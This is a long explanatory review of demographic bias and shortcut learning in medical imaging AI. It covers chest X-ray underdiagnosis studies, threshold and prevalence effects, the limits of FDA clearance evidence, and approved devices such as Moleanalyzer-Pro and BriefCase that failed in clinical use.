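Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for unequal errors in models trained on three such collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14 from NIH. They also trained models on all three together, a total of 707,626 images. They concentrated on the label "no finding", which applies when an image has none of the listed diseases. Underdiagnosis means that the model gives this label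 to a patient who does have a disease:

underdiagnosis rate in a group = P(model predicts "no finding" | patient in the group has a disease)

Overdiagnosis is the opposite error, when the model reports disease in a patient whose correct label is "no finding".

In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, the model underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford and combined data.

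In the NIH data, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80. The test set included few patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits people only if they have an illness that its institutes are studying. The evidence on race and insurance comes only from Boston because the other two collections did not include either.

Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. A model that was simply less accurate for a group would tend to make more errors of both kinds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore concluded that the models were selectively labelling patients in the more underdiagnosed groups as healthy. They suggested that the models might be amplifying doctors' known tendency to underdiagnose some of the same groups.

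Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the test could not establish this. The researchers they criticised had split each collection at random, so the test labels contained the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 500 sick and 500 healthy patients. Radiologists report every sick patient in group A but overlook 100 of the 500 in group B. One model detects 90% of sick patients in each group. A second model has learned to classify the kind of patient overlooked in group B as healthy. Both models wrongly flag 10% of healthy patients as sick.

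| | Group A, either model | Group B, equally accurate model | Group B, model that repeats the omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis according to the labels | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Overdiagnosis according to the labels | 10% | 23% | 10% |
| True underdiagnosis | 10% | 10% | 26% |

The model that repeats the radiologists' omissions seems perfectly fair. The model that is equally accurate in both groups seems to overdiagnose group B, because it detects 90 sick patients who are labelled healthy. No test against these labels can rank the two models correctly. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that relabelling the images is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

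Neither model in the table produces the pattern in the Boston data, where some groups had more underdiagnosis even when measured against the labels. But faulty labels could also produce this pattern if a model can recognise a patient's group. In the example, they reduce the recorded rate of disease in group B from 50% to 40%, so such a model may lower the disease scores of everyone in that group.

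The software that reads the reports also makes errors. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists' labels in which its F1 score for "no finding" was as low as 0.76. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 1. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that nobody had checked whether the software works equally well for different patient groups.

### The mix of patients in the training data

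Training reduces the average error over all images, so large groups influence the result more than small ones. White patients made up 67.6% of the Boston data for which race was known, and Asian patients 3.2%. Lowering the error rate for Asian patients by ten percentage points would therefore lower the overall rate by 0.32 points, while lowering the rate for White patients by half a point would lower the overall rate by 0.34 points. If the model cannot be improved in both ways, training will favour the second.

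However, small group sizes do not explain all of the underdiagnosis results. Women made up 48% of the Boston data and still had a higher underdiagnosis rate than men. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the worst results.

How disease is distributed between groups can matter more than the size of the groups. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) showed this with models that detect pleural effusion. In the original NIH images, patients with an effusion were about three years older on average than those without. The researchers widened the difference to 11.2 years by removing some older patients without effusions and some younger patients with them. They also made a balanced version in which age did not predict the diagnosis.

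The average AUROC was 0.901 with the skewed data and 0.883 with the balanced data, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have preferred the skewed data. But the models trained on it were far less fair. Among models that contained about the same amount of information about age, performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of age after training on the skewed data, compared with 1.6% after training on the balanced data. Because the researchers deliberately changed the mix of patients, this is stronger evidence that the mix caused the difference than a comparison between existing datasets would be.

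### One threshold for everyone

A single decision threshold can produce unequal errors even if the labels are correct and the model reads every group's images equally well. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used one threshold for all patients, chosen to maximize the F1 score. Bernhardt and colleagues replied that this should be expected to produce unequal errors because disease rates differ between the groups. In the Stanford data, the label "no finding" applied to 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of those under 40, compared with 7% and 15% of White women in the same age groups.

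The next table shows how large this effect could be. In this hypothetical example, a model has an AUROC of 0.86 in both age groups and gives each woman a well-calibrated probability of "no finding". The model classifies a woman as healthy if this probability is at least 0.3. For simplicity, the strength of the evidence in the images follows a bell curve of the same width for sick and healthy women.

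| | Over 40 (9% have no finding) | Under 40 (21% have no finding) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of health needed from the image | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Sick women declared healthy | 4% | 14% |
| Healthy women flagged as sick | 59% | 33% |
| Share of women declared healthy who are sick | 51% | 45% |

The first row is a likelihood ratio. The model classifies an older woman as healthy only if her image's appearance is at least 4.3 times as common among healthy women as among sick ones. For a younger woman, 1.6 times is enough, because she was more likely to be healthy to begin with. The model therefore misses disease in more than three times as large a share of younger women as of older women, although it reads both groups' images equally well.

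The calculation reproduces the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, in which one error rate rises as the other falls. It also reproduces their finding that, among patients the models declared healthy, younger ones were less likely than older ones to be ill. A difference in prevalence could therefore account for much of the gap between age groups.

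This explanation works only if the model's score depends on age in some way. A model whose score did not depend on age would require the same evidence in both groups, and its error rates in this example would be the same for both. Bernhardt and colleagues' argument about prevalence therefore does not settle whether a model should be allowed to use the patient's age, sex or race.

Separate thresholds could remove the gap. If the threshold for younger women rose to about 0.54, the model would miss 4% of sick women and flag 59% of healthy women in both groups. But among the women it declared healthy, 51% of the older group and 28% of the younger group would actually be sick. When prevalence differs between groups, no imperfect model can have the same three rates in both.

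Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give several reasons against setting separate thresholds for each patient group. Small groups have too few patients for a reliable estimate, and the number of thresholds multiplies when developers combine race, sex and age. Hospitals would need to know each patient's group, and racial categories have unclear boundaries. If the model is less accurate on one group's images, making both error rates equal across groups may require deliberately worsening its performance for another group.

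The two sides moved closer in later correspondence. Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, reports that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several points about prevalence, biased data and the labelling software. They maintained that the datasets are biased and that developers must deal with this before hospitals use the models. Their original paper had argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where prevalence differs, because a sick patient whom the model misses suffers the same harm either way.

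The unequal error rates are well documented and amount to a biased function, but the evidence that the models copied or amplified doctors' underdiagnosis is much weaker. Testing that would require labels that do not depend on the original reports, such as new readings by several radiologists or CT results. The cause matters in practice because new thresholds or a different weighting of patients can correct for prevalence but cannot restore a diagnosis missing from the labels.

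### Reading race, sex and age from images

A model may be able to infer a patient's age or race from an image even when neither is recorded. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, a review, describes experiments by Banerjee and colleagues in which networks predicted self-reported race from several kinds of medical image, including chest CT, and also succeeded on external data. The information was spread across all regions of the image and remained even when the researchers degraded the images until experts could no longer recognise them as medical. Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray.

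Those networks were trained to predict race. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023, later published in *Nature Medicine*), Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined whether models trained only to detect disease also encode such attributes, and whether this encoding is associated with unequal errors. They used six chest X-ray datasets from several countries, training the models on the Boston data and keeping the other five mainly to test whether fairness carries over to new hospitals.

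The researchers trained 3,456 models, covering every combination of four labels (no finding, enlarged heart, effusion and pneumothorax) and four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together). For each combination, they used six training methods, each with 12 settings and three random seeds per setting. They measured how strongly each model encoded an attribute by the AUROC of a probe that predicted the patient's group from the model's internal features.

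To measure unfairness, they compared the rates at which the model missed disease in two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The differences reached 30 percentage points for age. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger differences:

| Label and attribute | Correlation between encoding and unequal errors |
|---|---|
| No finding, age | 0.82 |
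| No finding, sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart, age | 0.81 |
| Effusion, race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax, sex | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues also tested models for eye and skin images. A model for retinal disease had a 43-point difference in missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but only a 3-point difference between men and women. For skin images, the differences were below 2 points, so using images does not inevitably lead to unequal errors.

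The paper concludes that medical imaging models use demographic shortcuts. Trafton, writing for MIT, says only that they may. The correlations support the weaker claim because they compare different models, and some training settings might increase both demographic encoding and unequal errors without one causing the other.

The threshold calculation suggests another reason for caution, because a model that recognises age and gives each age group well-calibrated probabilities will have unequal error rates at a single threshold. Yang and colleagues used one threshold for all groups in each comparison, and their models showed the expected trade-off. For "no finding", models with more equal error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. Some of the models with unequal errors may have been using age to estimate risk correctly.

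Brown and colleagues provide more direct evidence that how strongly a model encodes an attribute is a poor measure of harm. In their effusion experiment, models that encoded age to a similar degree ranged from almost perfectly fair to very unfair, depending on the training data. They also examined a skin model that encoded age strongly and detected acne much less reliably in older patients. To test whether the model relied on age, they varied how strongly it encoded age, but this had no clear effect on the gap (p = 0.07). The acne model had a biased function, but they could not show that an age shortcut caused it.

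Foundation models show these differences too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) applied the same measure of underdiagnosis to a model trained on images and text. In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Groups with more underdiagnosis again tended to have less overdiagnosis, so prevalence and the choice of threshold could explain part of the result.

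Such differences could also pass from a foundation model to the products built on it. If the encoder retains age or race, a head could learn to rely on them, as the heads in Kina and Petersen's study relied on chest drains. Kina and Petersen did not test this for age or race.

### When a model may use a patient's group

Some uses of age, sex or ethnicity are ordinary medicine. Breast cancer is much more common in women, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. Brown and colleagues argue that removing such information from a model can make its diagnoses worse. In the example of women with and without findings, suppose a younger and an older woman have X-rays that look the same, and this appearance is three times as common among healthy women as among sick ones. The correct probability of "no finding" is 44% for the younger woman and 23% for the older one. A model that ignored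 age would give both women the same probability, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

The argument against using the patient's group is that it harms patients who are unusual for that group. Doctors may already not expect breast cancer in a man or melanoma in a dark-skinned patient, and a model that lowers these patients' scores because of their group makes a missed diagnosis more likely. Better average accuracy does not help them. Requiring equal underdiagnosis rates would protect them better, but it would cause more false alarms or worse calibration for others in the group.

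Both sides would accept that the recorded difference in risk has to be real. In the Stanford data, 21% of Black women under 40 had no finding, compared with 15% of White women of the same age. Doctors may order X-rays for young Black women earlier in an illness, or radiologists may miss more of their disease. In the second case, a model that uses the 21% figure would miss more disease because radiologists had missed it before. The images and labels alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

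In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend starting from a causal model of how race, access to care and illness affect one another. One standard they describe, counterfactual fairness, requires a person's result to be the same as if they had belonged to another group. They concede that several causal models can fit the same data, so developers also need experiments and expert knowledge. A strict version of counterfactual fairness would forbid even using sex to predict breast cancer, so developers would still have to decide which causal effects are acceptable.

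Yang and colleagues take an intermediate position, in which a model may rely on an attribute to the extent that the attribute truly affects the disease. Sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer. Race may affect disease only indirectly, for example through income. That relationship can change with place and time, so a model that learned it in Boston could be wrong elsewhere. Yang and colleagues would let those who deploy the model decide how to handle such indirect effects.

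Brown and colleagues count a model's use of an attribute as a shortcut if it makes errors less equal without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. This definition is broader than the usual one because it does not require the model to fail when conditions change. In their effusion experiment with skewed data, reducing the model's information about age roughly halved the unfairness and slightly lowered overall performance. Whether that model's use of age counts as a shortcut therefore depends on how much performance a hospital is willing to give up for more equal errors.

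## What pre-approval validation checks and what it leaves out

A company that seeks FDA clearance for imaging software usually runs it on stored images and compares its output with radiologists' readings. This measures average accuracy well but rarely shows which features the model uses. It reveals differences in error rates only between groups the company chose to analyze separately.

### How companies assemble a test set

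Most of these tests are retrospective, which means hospitals took the images before the test began. A prospective study follows new patients while the software runs. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026) found that companies tested 68.6% of the orthopaedic devices on past cases and 8.6% in a formal trial. For the other 22.8%, companies reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to the predicate.

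Companies also add extra patients with the disease to their test sets, because a random sample would contain too few. The test set for BriefCase, a pneumothorax triage tool, had 139 positive X-rays out of 619, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*. At a prevalence of 2%, the company would have needed about 7,000 consecutive X-rays to find 139 positive ones.

Enrichment does not distort sensitivity or specificity if the extra cases resemble ordinary ones. But a company that searches old reports for the word "pneumothorax" will mostly find cases that someone noticed at the time, and many of those patients will already have a chest drain. Public image collections have the same problem. Innolitics describes another pneumothorax triage tool that its maker tested on three public collections. One was the NIH collection, where Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of test images with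 pneumothorax.

Suppose a model finds 98% of pneumothoraces in patients with a drain and 60% in patients without one. If 80% of the positive validation images show a drain, the model's measured sensitivity is 90%. In an emergency department where only 10% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, its sensitivity is 64%.

### One FDA summary, line by line

TechCare Trauma, made by the Paris company Milvue, draws boxes around suspected fractures on X-rays. It also looks for elbow joint effusion, a build-up of fluid that can accompany a fracture. The FDA cleared it in January 2025 and published Milvue's 17-page summary of the evidence.

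Milvue trained the model on 95,266 images from patients aged 0 to 102. The company does not name the hospitals, say who labelled the images or give the share that showed a fracture. Readers therefore can't tell whether one hospital supplied most of the fractures. That kind of imbalance led Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models to use the hospital as a shortcut.

The next part of the summary compares the product with its predicate, BoneView 1.1-US. The two products have the same intended use and both use "supervised deep learning". This comparison cannot reveal a shortcut, because two models of the same type can rely on different cues. Gleamer's *BoneView 1.1-US 510(k) Summary* (2023) names an earlier version of BoneView as that version's predicate, and Innolitics reports that Gleamer ran no new clinical study for the update. The company tested the software on 2,000 children's X-rays and otherwise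 relied on the earlier version's study, in which 24 readers assessed 480 cases.

Milvue's stand-alone test used 4,109 fracture images from adults and 2,872 from children. They came from at least four US states and at least 14 equipment makers, and none had been used in training. A cue found only in the training hospitals would probably have failed on these images and lowered the score.

Milvue does not say how it selected the test cases or how many showed a fracture. The widths of its confidence intervals imply that a little over 40% of the adult images showed one. At that prevalence, about 87% of the images the software marks as definite fractures would show a fracture. In a clinic where 15% of X-rays show a fracture, the figure would be about 62%.

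The summary also has no results for patients with plaster casts or metal plates. Like chest drains, these are treatments that staff apply after making the diagnosis. If the test set included follow-up X-rays, a model that recognised casts would score well on them but be of little use to a patient who had just fallen.

The reference standard is one of the stronger parts of the evidence. Two specialist radiologists read each case independently, and a third settled disagreements. Milvue used musculoskeletal specialists for adults and paediatric specialists for children. Such a panel can find fractures that the original doctors missed, so it could expose a model that had learned to miss the same ones in one group of patients. But the panel looked at the same X-rays as the software, so a fracture visible only on CT would be labelled as no fracture.

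Milvue measured an AUROC of 0.962 in both adults and children and described the performance as homogeneous. Its subgroup results are less uniform:

| Group | Images | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 | 2,205 | 0.972 | 0.965 to 0.977 |
| Adults 65 and over | 1,904 | 0.950 | 0.940 to 0.959 |
| Children under 2 | 96 | 0.948 | 0.888 to 0.992 |
| Children's hips and pelvises | 221 | 0.893 | 0.849 to 0.931 |
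| Adults, Konica Minolta equipment | 2,617 | 0.952 | 0.944 to 0.959 |
| Adults, Siemens equipment | 1,107 | 0.974 | 0.963 to 0.984 |

Given one image with a fracture and one without, the software ranks them in the wrong order 5.0% of the time for adults aged 65 and over, compared with 2.8% for younger adults. This function is mildly biased, possibly because fractures are harder to see in older bones.

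The weakest result is for children's hips and pelvises, and BoneView covered those areas only in adults. BoneView did not cover children under 2, and the stand-alone fracture test had just 96 images from that age group. Milvue nevertheless concluded that its differences from the predicate raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness.

The results by equipment maker help check whether the model uses the make of machine as a shortcut. Each figure compares only images from the same make, so a model that used nothing but the make would score 0.5 for every make. The lowest figure was 0.933, so the make cannot account for much of the overall score. A cue that separates hospitals or departments could still contribute, because Konica Minolta machines alone produced 64% of the adult images. Milvue says it analysed its reader study by US state and ethnicity but publishes no figures for either.

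In that reader study, clinicians assessed 304 adult and 256 paediatric cases for fractures with and without the software, at least a month apart. With the software, their sensitivity for adult fractures rose from 80.7% to 98.3%, while their specificity changed little, from 81.5% to 82.7%. This rise in sensitivity is the best evidence in the summary against a shortcut based on casts, because the readers could already see the casts and software that recognised only casts would hardly have helped them. The study does not show whether patients received better treatment, because it used only past cases.

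### What other companies disclose

Milvue's summary is more informative than most. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined public information on 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023. Companies reported the location of their test sites for 18.4% of the devices, the sample size for 46.7%, patient demographics for 4.5% and some assessment of bias for 8.7%. The full submissions, which are confidential, may contain more.

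Where companies gave a sample size, the median was 300 patients, which is too few for most subgroup comparisons. If 100 of the 300 have the disease and ten of those 100 belong to a minority group, a model that detects nine of the ten has a measured sensitivity of 90% for that group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%.

An earlier Stanford study, published in 2021, found the same median. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) summarises that study, which covered 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Companies had tested 126 of them only retrospectively, including all 54 that the researchers rated as high risk. Public documents did not report a test at more than one site for 93 devices, and they mentioned demographic subgroup results for only 17.

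To see what a single-site test can miss, the Stanford team trained three versions of a pneumothorax detector, one each on images from Stanford, NIH and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and tested each at all three hospitals. The Stanford version was almost 10% less accurate at the other two, according to Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021).

On Boston's patients, the version trained in Boston had an AUROC 0.024 higher for White patients than for Black patients. For the versions trained elsewhere, the gaps were 0.043 and 0.109. A small gap at the training hospital therefore does not guarantee a small gap at another hospital. Wu and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy to the hospitals' patient demographics, but their test did not separate these from differences in equipment, labels or treatment. The test showed distribution shift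 and unequal errors, but it did not show that the models relied on a shortcut.

The most recent count of clinical trials, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., PLOS Digital Health, 2026), covered every AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Twelve devices had peer-reviewed publications, and three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. In radiology, which accounts for most AI devices, only 3 of 1,059 had a registered trial. Most of the trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome.

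The figure of three may be too low, because the researchers took trial numbers from FDA's summary pages and could have missed a trial that a company did not mention there. They also acknowledge that companies may hold unpublished studies. The count of 34 may be slightly too high, since the paper's own breakdown lists four of those trials as retrospective. The researchers did not compare these devices with ones that do not use AI, which might also have few trials. Still, even a large undercount would not change the main result. If the researchers had missed nine out of ten outcome studies, the true share would be only about 2%.

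European buyers usually have less public information. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate the clinical evidence for their products but requires a public summary only for implants and class III devices. Few AI products are in either category. *Tempering Expectations on the Medical Artificial Intelligence Revolution* cites an older survey of 100 CE-marked AI products, two of which were in class III. The survey found no peer-reviewed study of performance for 64 of the 100.

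### Why an external test is not proof

Testing at more hospitals would close some of these gaps, but it exposes a shortcut only if the cue is less closely tied to the disease at the new hospital. Suppose casts appear in 40% of X-rays with a fracture and 2% of those without, at both the training hospital and the new one. A rule that flags every X-ray with a cast, using no information about the bone, would have a sensitivity of 40%, a specificity of 98% and an AUROC of 0.69 at both hospitals.

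The COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues studied could still use cues such as the patient's position in the external test. The models kept half of their original performance, but because some of that came from such cues, the researchers concluded that less than half of the original performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

An external test can also mislead by averaging over patients. Models that do better on data like their training data often do better on data from elsewhere too, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT tested this interpretation in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). They trained 1,800 models to separate chest X-rays with any abnormal finding from those without. The training images came from four public collections, and the external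 test used 71,433 images from Boston.

The correlation between the models' accuracy on the training collections and their accuracy on all the Boston images was 0.86. The researchers then used an optimisation program to find a subset of the Boston images in which the relationship reversed. In a subset of 55,000 images, roughly three-quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that were more accurate on the training collections tended to be less accurate on these images.

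It may seem impossible for a better model to be worse for most patients. An invented comparison of two models on 10,000 new patients shows how it can happen:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the training data | 80% | 85% |
| Correct among 7,500 new patients | 5,700 (76%) | 5,550 (74%) |
| Correct among the other 2,500 | 1,500 (60%) | 2,000 (80%) |
| Correct among all 10,000 | 7,200 (72%) | 7,550 (75.5%) |

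Model B performs much better on a quarter of the patients and slightly worse on the rest. Its average is therefore higher, so a hospital that compared only the averages would buy it.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, put the result more strongly in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 75% is for the chest X-rays and the 6% is for a collection of drawings and photographs of everyday objects. For tumour detection in tissue slides, the figures were 25% and 40% at two hospitals.

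These percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The correlation describes a tendency across many models and does not mean that the top model came last. It also does not measure how much accuracy patients in the subset lose, which is only two percentage points in the table above.

A program that searches for a reversal could find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and checked the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, while the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. Chance selection or difficult images are therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, though the check used new models, not new patients.

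Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversal to spurious cues but did not alter any cue to confirm this. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with disease of the pleura (the lining of the lung) or an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest). That result is more useful to hospitals than the explanation, because a buyer can measure accuracy in those patients without knowing the cause.

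### The case for the present system

A 510(k) clearance means that the FDA has judged a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It is not a finding that patients will live longer or recover faster. This narrower standard is reasonable for a fracture detector. Doctors already know that treating fractures helps, so software that helps them find more fractures will probably do some good.

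The argument is weaker for a sepsis score, whose alerts can be accurate and still come too late. Nor does it justify gaps in accuracy testing, such as not checking whether a fracture detector works on images without a cast. Others also rely on clearance for more than FDA intends. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that insurers pay for cleared devices without evidence on outcomes, and that companies use US clearance to sell in countries with little capacity to review devices themselves. FDA has shown some interest in broader evidence. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that the agency has begun selecting companies for a pilot programme on digital devices and patient outcomes.

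Companies can also object that trials are slow and expensive. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a software version may be obsolete before its trial ends. They propose prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, followed by outcome trials of at least 2,000.

A trial of 2,000 patients would probably be too small in many cases. With 1,000 patients in each arm, it has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a complication rate from 5% to about 2.6%. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4.5%, a more plausible benefit for software that assists a radiologist, would take about 28,000 patients in each arm. Requiring such a trial for every update of every product would stop most of them from reaching hospitals.

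The cost of outcome trials is a good reason not to demand them routinely, but many of the missing checks are cheaper and do not need a trial. Someone could go through Milvue's test images and record which ones show a cast, as a radiologist did for chest drains in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study. Reporting accuracy separately for each hospital requires no new patients.

The remaining defence is that a clinician reads the output and can overrule it. When FDA authorised OsteoDetect, an earlier tool for wrist fractures, it stressed that the software was an adjunct to the clinician's own review and did not replace it. Milvue's instructions are similar. Milvue's reader study supports this defence for false alarms, because specificity did not fall when readers used the software.

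Missed disease is harder for a clinician to catch than a false alarm, because a clinician can look inside a box drawn by the software and see that the bone is intact, but nothing on the screen draws attention to a fracture the software failed to mark. TechCare Trauma's intended users include family doctors, who have less training than radiologists in finding such fractures unaided. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of care-management programmes also showed that doctors who had the final say corrected little of an algorithm's bias.

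Milvue's results show how readers performed overall. To judge whether clinicians are an adequate safeguard, a hospital would need to know how often they found the fractures the software missed, and whether they found fewer of those fractures with the software than without it. Milvue could calculate both from the readings it already has, but its public summary doesn't include either.

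## Approved products whose faults appeared in use

Researchers have tested several approved products on patients from ordinary clinics and found serious faults. These products were authorized for sale as medical devices, unlike the Epic Sepsis Model, which the FDA had not reviewed. One fault came from a shortcut and another from an update to the X-ray machines. The causes of the others are partly or wholly unknown.

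### Surgical ink and a skin-lesion network

Moleanalyzer-Pro, from the German company FotoFinder, is a convolutional network that scores close-up photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A score of 0.5 or more counts as suspicious. European rules did not require the maker to publish its evidence, but a comparison with 64 dermatologists, listed in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, suggests what buyers could expect. On the same 100 images, the network had a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 68.8%, while the dermatologists averaged 77.1% and 69.5%.

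In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested the network, which was already approved as a medical device in the European market. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without marks from a gentian violet pen, which surgeons use to draw on skin. They then cropped the marked photographs by hand to remove the ink.

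| | No ink | Ink | Ink cropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged, of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Benign moles flagged, of 107 | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| AUROC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

The network flagged 41 more benign moles when there was ink on the skin. Only the ink had changed, so this shows that the network used a shortcut. The evidence comes from many more cases than the marker swap in the COVID-19 study. Heat maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects the score, also linked the false alarms to the blue marks.

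Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma from its training set of more than 120,000 images. Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion before they cut it out, so ink may have been more common in the photographs of melanomas. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested only the finished network, not its training images.

Specificity was higher in the cropped images than in the images that never had ink, which suggests that cropping did more than remove the effect of the ink. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame, and either change could have raised specificity. The difference between the first two columns is therefore the better measure of the ink's effect.

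AUROC fell by much less than specificity because the ink raised the scores of melanomas as well as moles. When every lesion had ink, most melanomas still outscored most moles. In a clinic where only some lesions have ink, a marked mole could outscore an unmarked melanoma, and no single threshold would suit both marked and unmarked lesions.

In a group of 1,000 lesions that included 50 melanomas, the software would, at the measured rates, flag about 48 melanomas and 151 benign moles if no ink appeared in the photographs. If ink appeared in every photograph, it would flag all 50 melanomas and about 515 benign moles, and a doctor who followed its advice would remove hundreds of harmless moles. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping ink out of the photographs, which is easy for a clinic that knows about the problem.

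### The same network in Australian clinics

A test of Moleanalyzer-Pro at two skin cancer clinics in Queensland produced much worse results, and the reason is unclear. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, studied 373 lesions that experienced general practitioners had examined through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier, and thought might be melanoma. The doctors photographed each lesion, removed it and sent it to a pathologist. They looked up the software's score only after the consultation, so it could not influence their decision.

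The software flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas that the pathologists found, a sensitivity of 63.2%, and correctly cleared 139 of the other 259 lesions, a specificity of 53.7%. Its AUROC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other. About 31% of all lesions were melanomas, compared with 38% of those it flagged and 23% of those it cleared. If doctors had removed only the lesions it flagged, they would have avoided 139 unnecessary operations but left 42 melanomas in place.

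Miller and colleagues compare these results with American and European studies of the same device, in which sensitivity ranged from 81.6% to 97.1% and specificity from 78.8% to 88.9%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of lesions, because the Queensland doctors had already dismissed the obviously harmless moles, which are the easiest for software to classify. If the software cleared 95% of obviously harmless moles and 54% of harmless moles that looked doubtful, its specificity would be 54% in a sample like this one and about 75% in a sample with equal numbers of both.

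The melanomas were also hard to detect. In 85 of the 114, the cancer had not yet grown below the top layer of skin, and the other 29 were no more than 1 mm deep. But the software found only 21 of those 29 (72.4%), so early disease does not fully explain the low sensitivity.

Distribution shift is another possible explanation. One clinic had advertised for people who played sport outdoors, and many of its patients were surfers with heavy exposure to the sun. If the training images contained little sun-damaged skin, the software could have been less accurate on it. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation or vary ink or any other cue, so the cause of the product's poor performance on these lesions remains unknown.

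### A neck-fracture detector

BriefCase, from the Israeli company Aidoc, searches CT scans of the neck for fractures and sends the radiologist a pop-up alert. The FDA cleared it in May 2019. The predicate was Aidoc's own tool for finding bleeding in the brain, which the company said differed only in its training images.

According to the public summary reproduced in Innolitics' *BriefCase* (2019), Aidoc tested the software on 186 past cases from three sites, about half of them with a fracture. Sensitivity and specificity both met the company's goal of more than 80%. The table compares that test with two later hospital studies.

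| | Aidoc's test | University of Wisconsin | University of Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 186 | 1,904 | 2,663 |
| What counted as positive | Fracture | Any fracture, new or old | Acute (new) fracture |
| Positive scans | About half | 122 | 108 |
| Sensitivity | 91.7% | 54.9% | 83.3% |
| Specificity | 88.6% | 94.1% | 98.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 47.2% | 38.7% | 76% |

The Wisconsin figures come from *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Voter, Larson and colleagues, 2021). The software missed 55 of 122 fractures. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity was 45.7% to 63.9%, well below the 82.7% to 96.9% in Aidoc's own test, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

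A stricter threshold wouldn't explain much of the difference either. Raising the threshold enough to increase specificity from 88.6% to 94.1% would lower sensitivity from 91.7% to about 85%, not to 55%. This assumes that the strength of the evidence for a fracture follows bell curves of equal width in scans with and without one.

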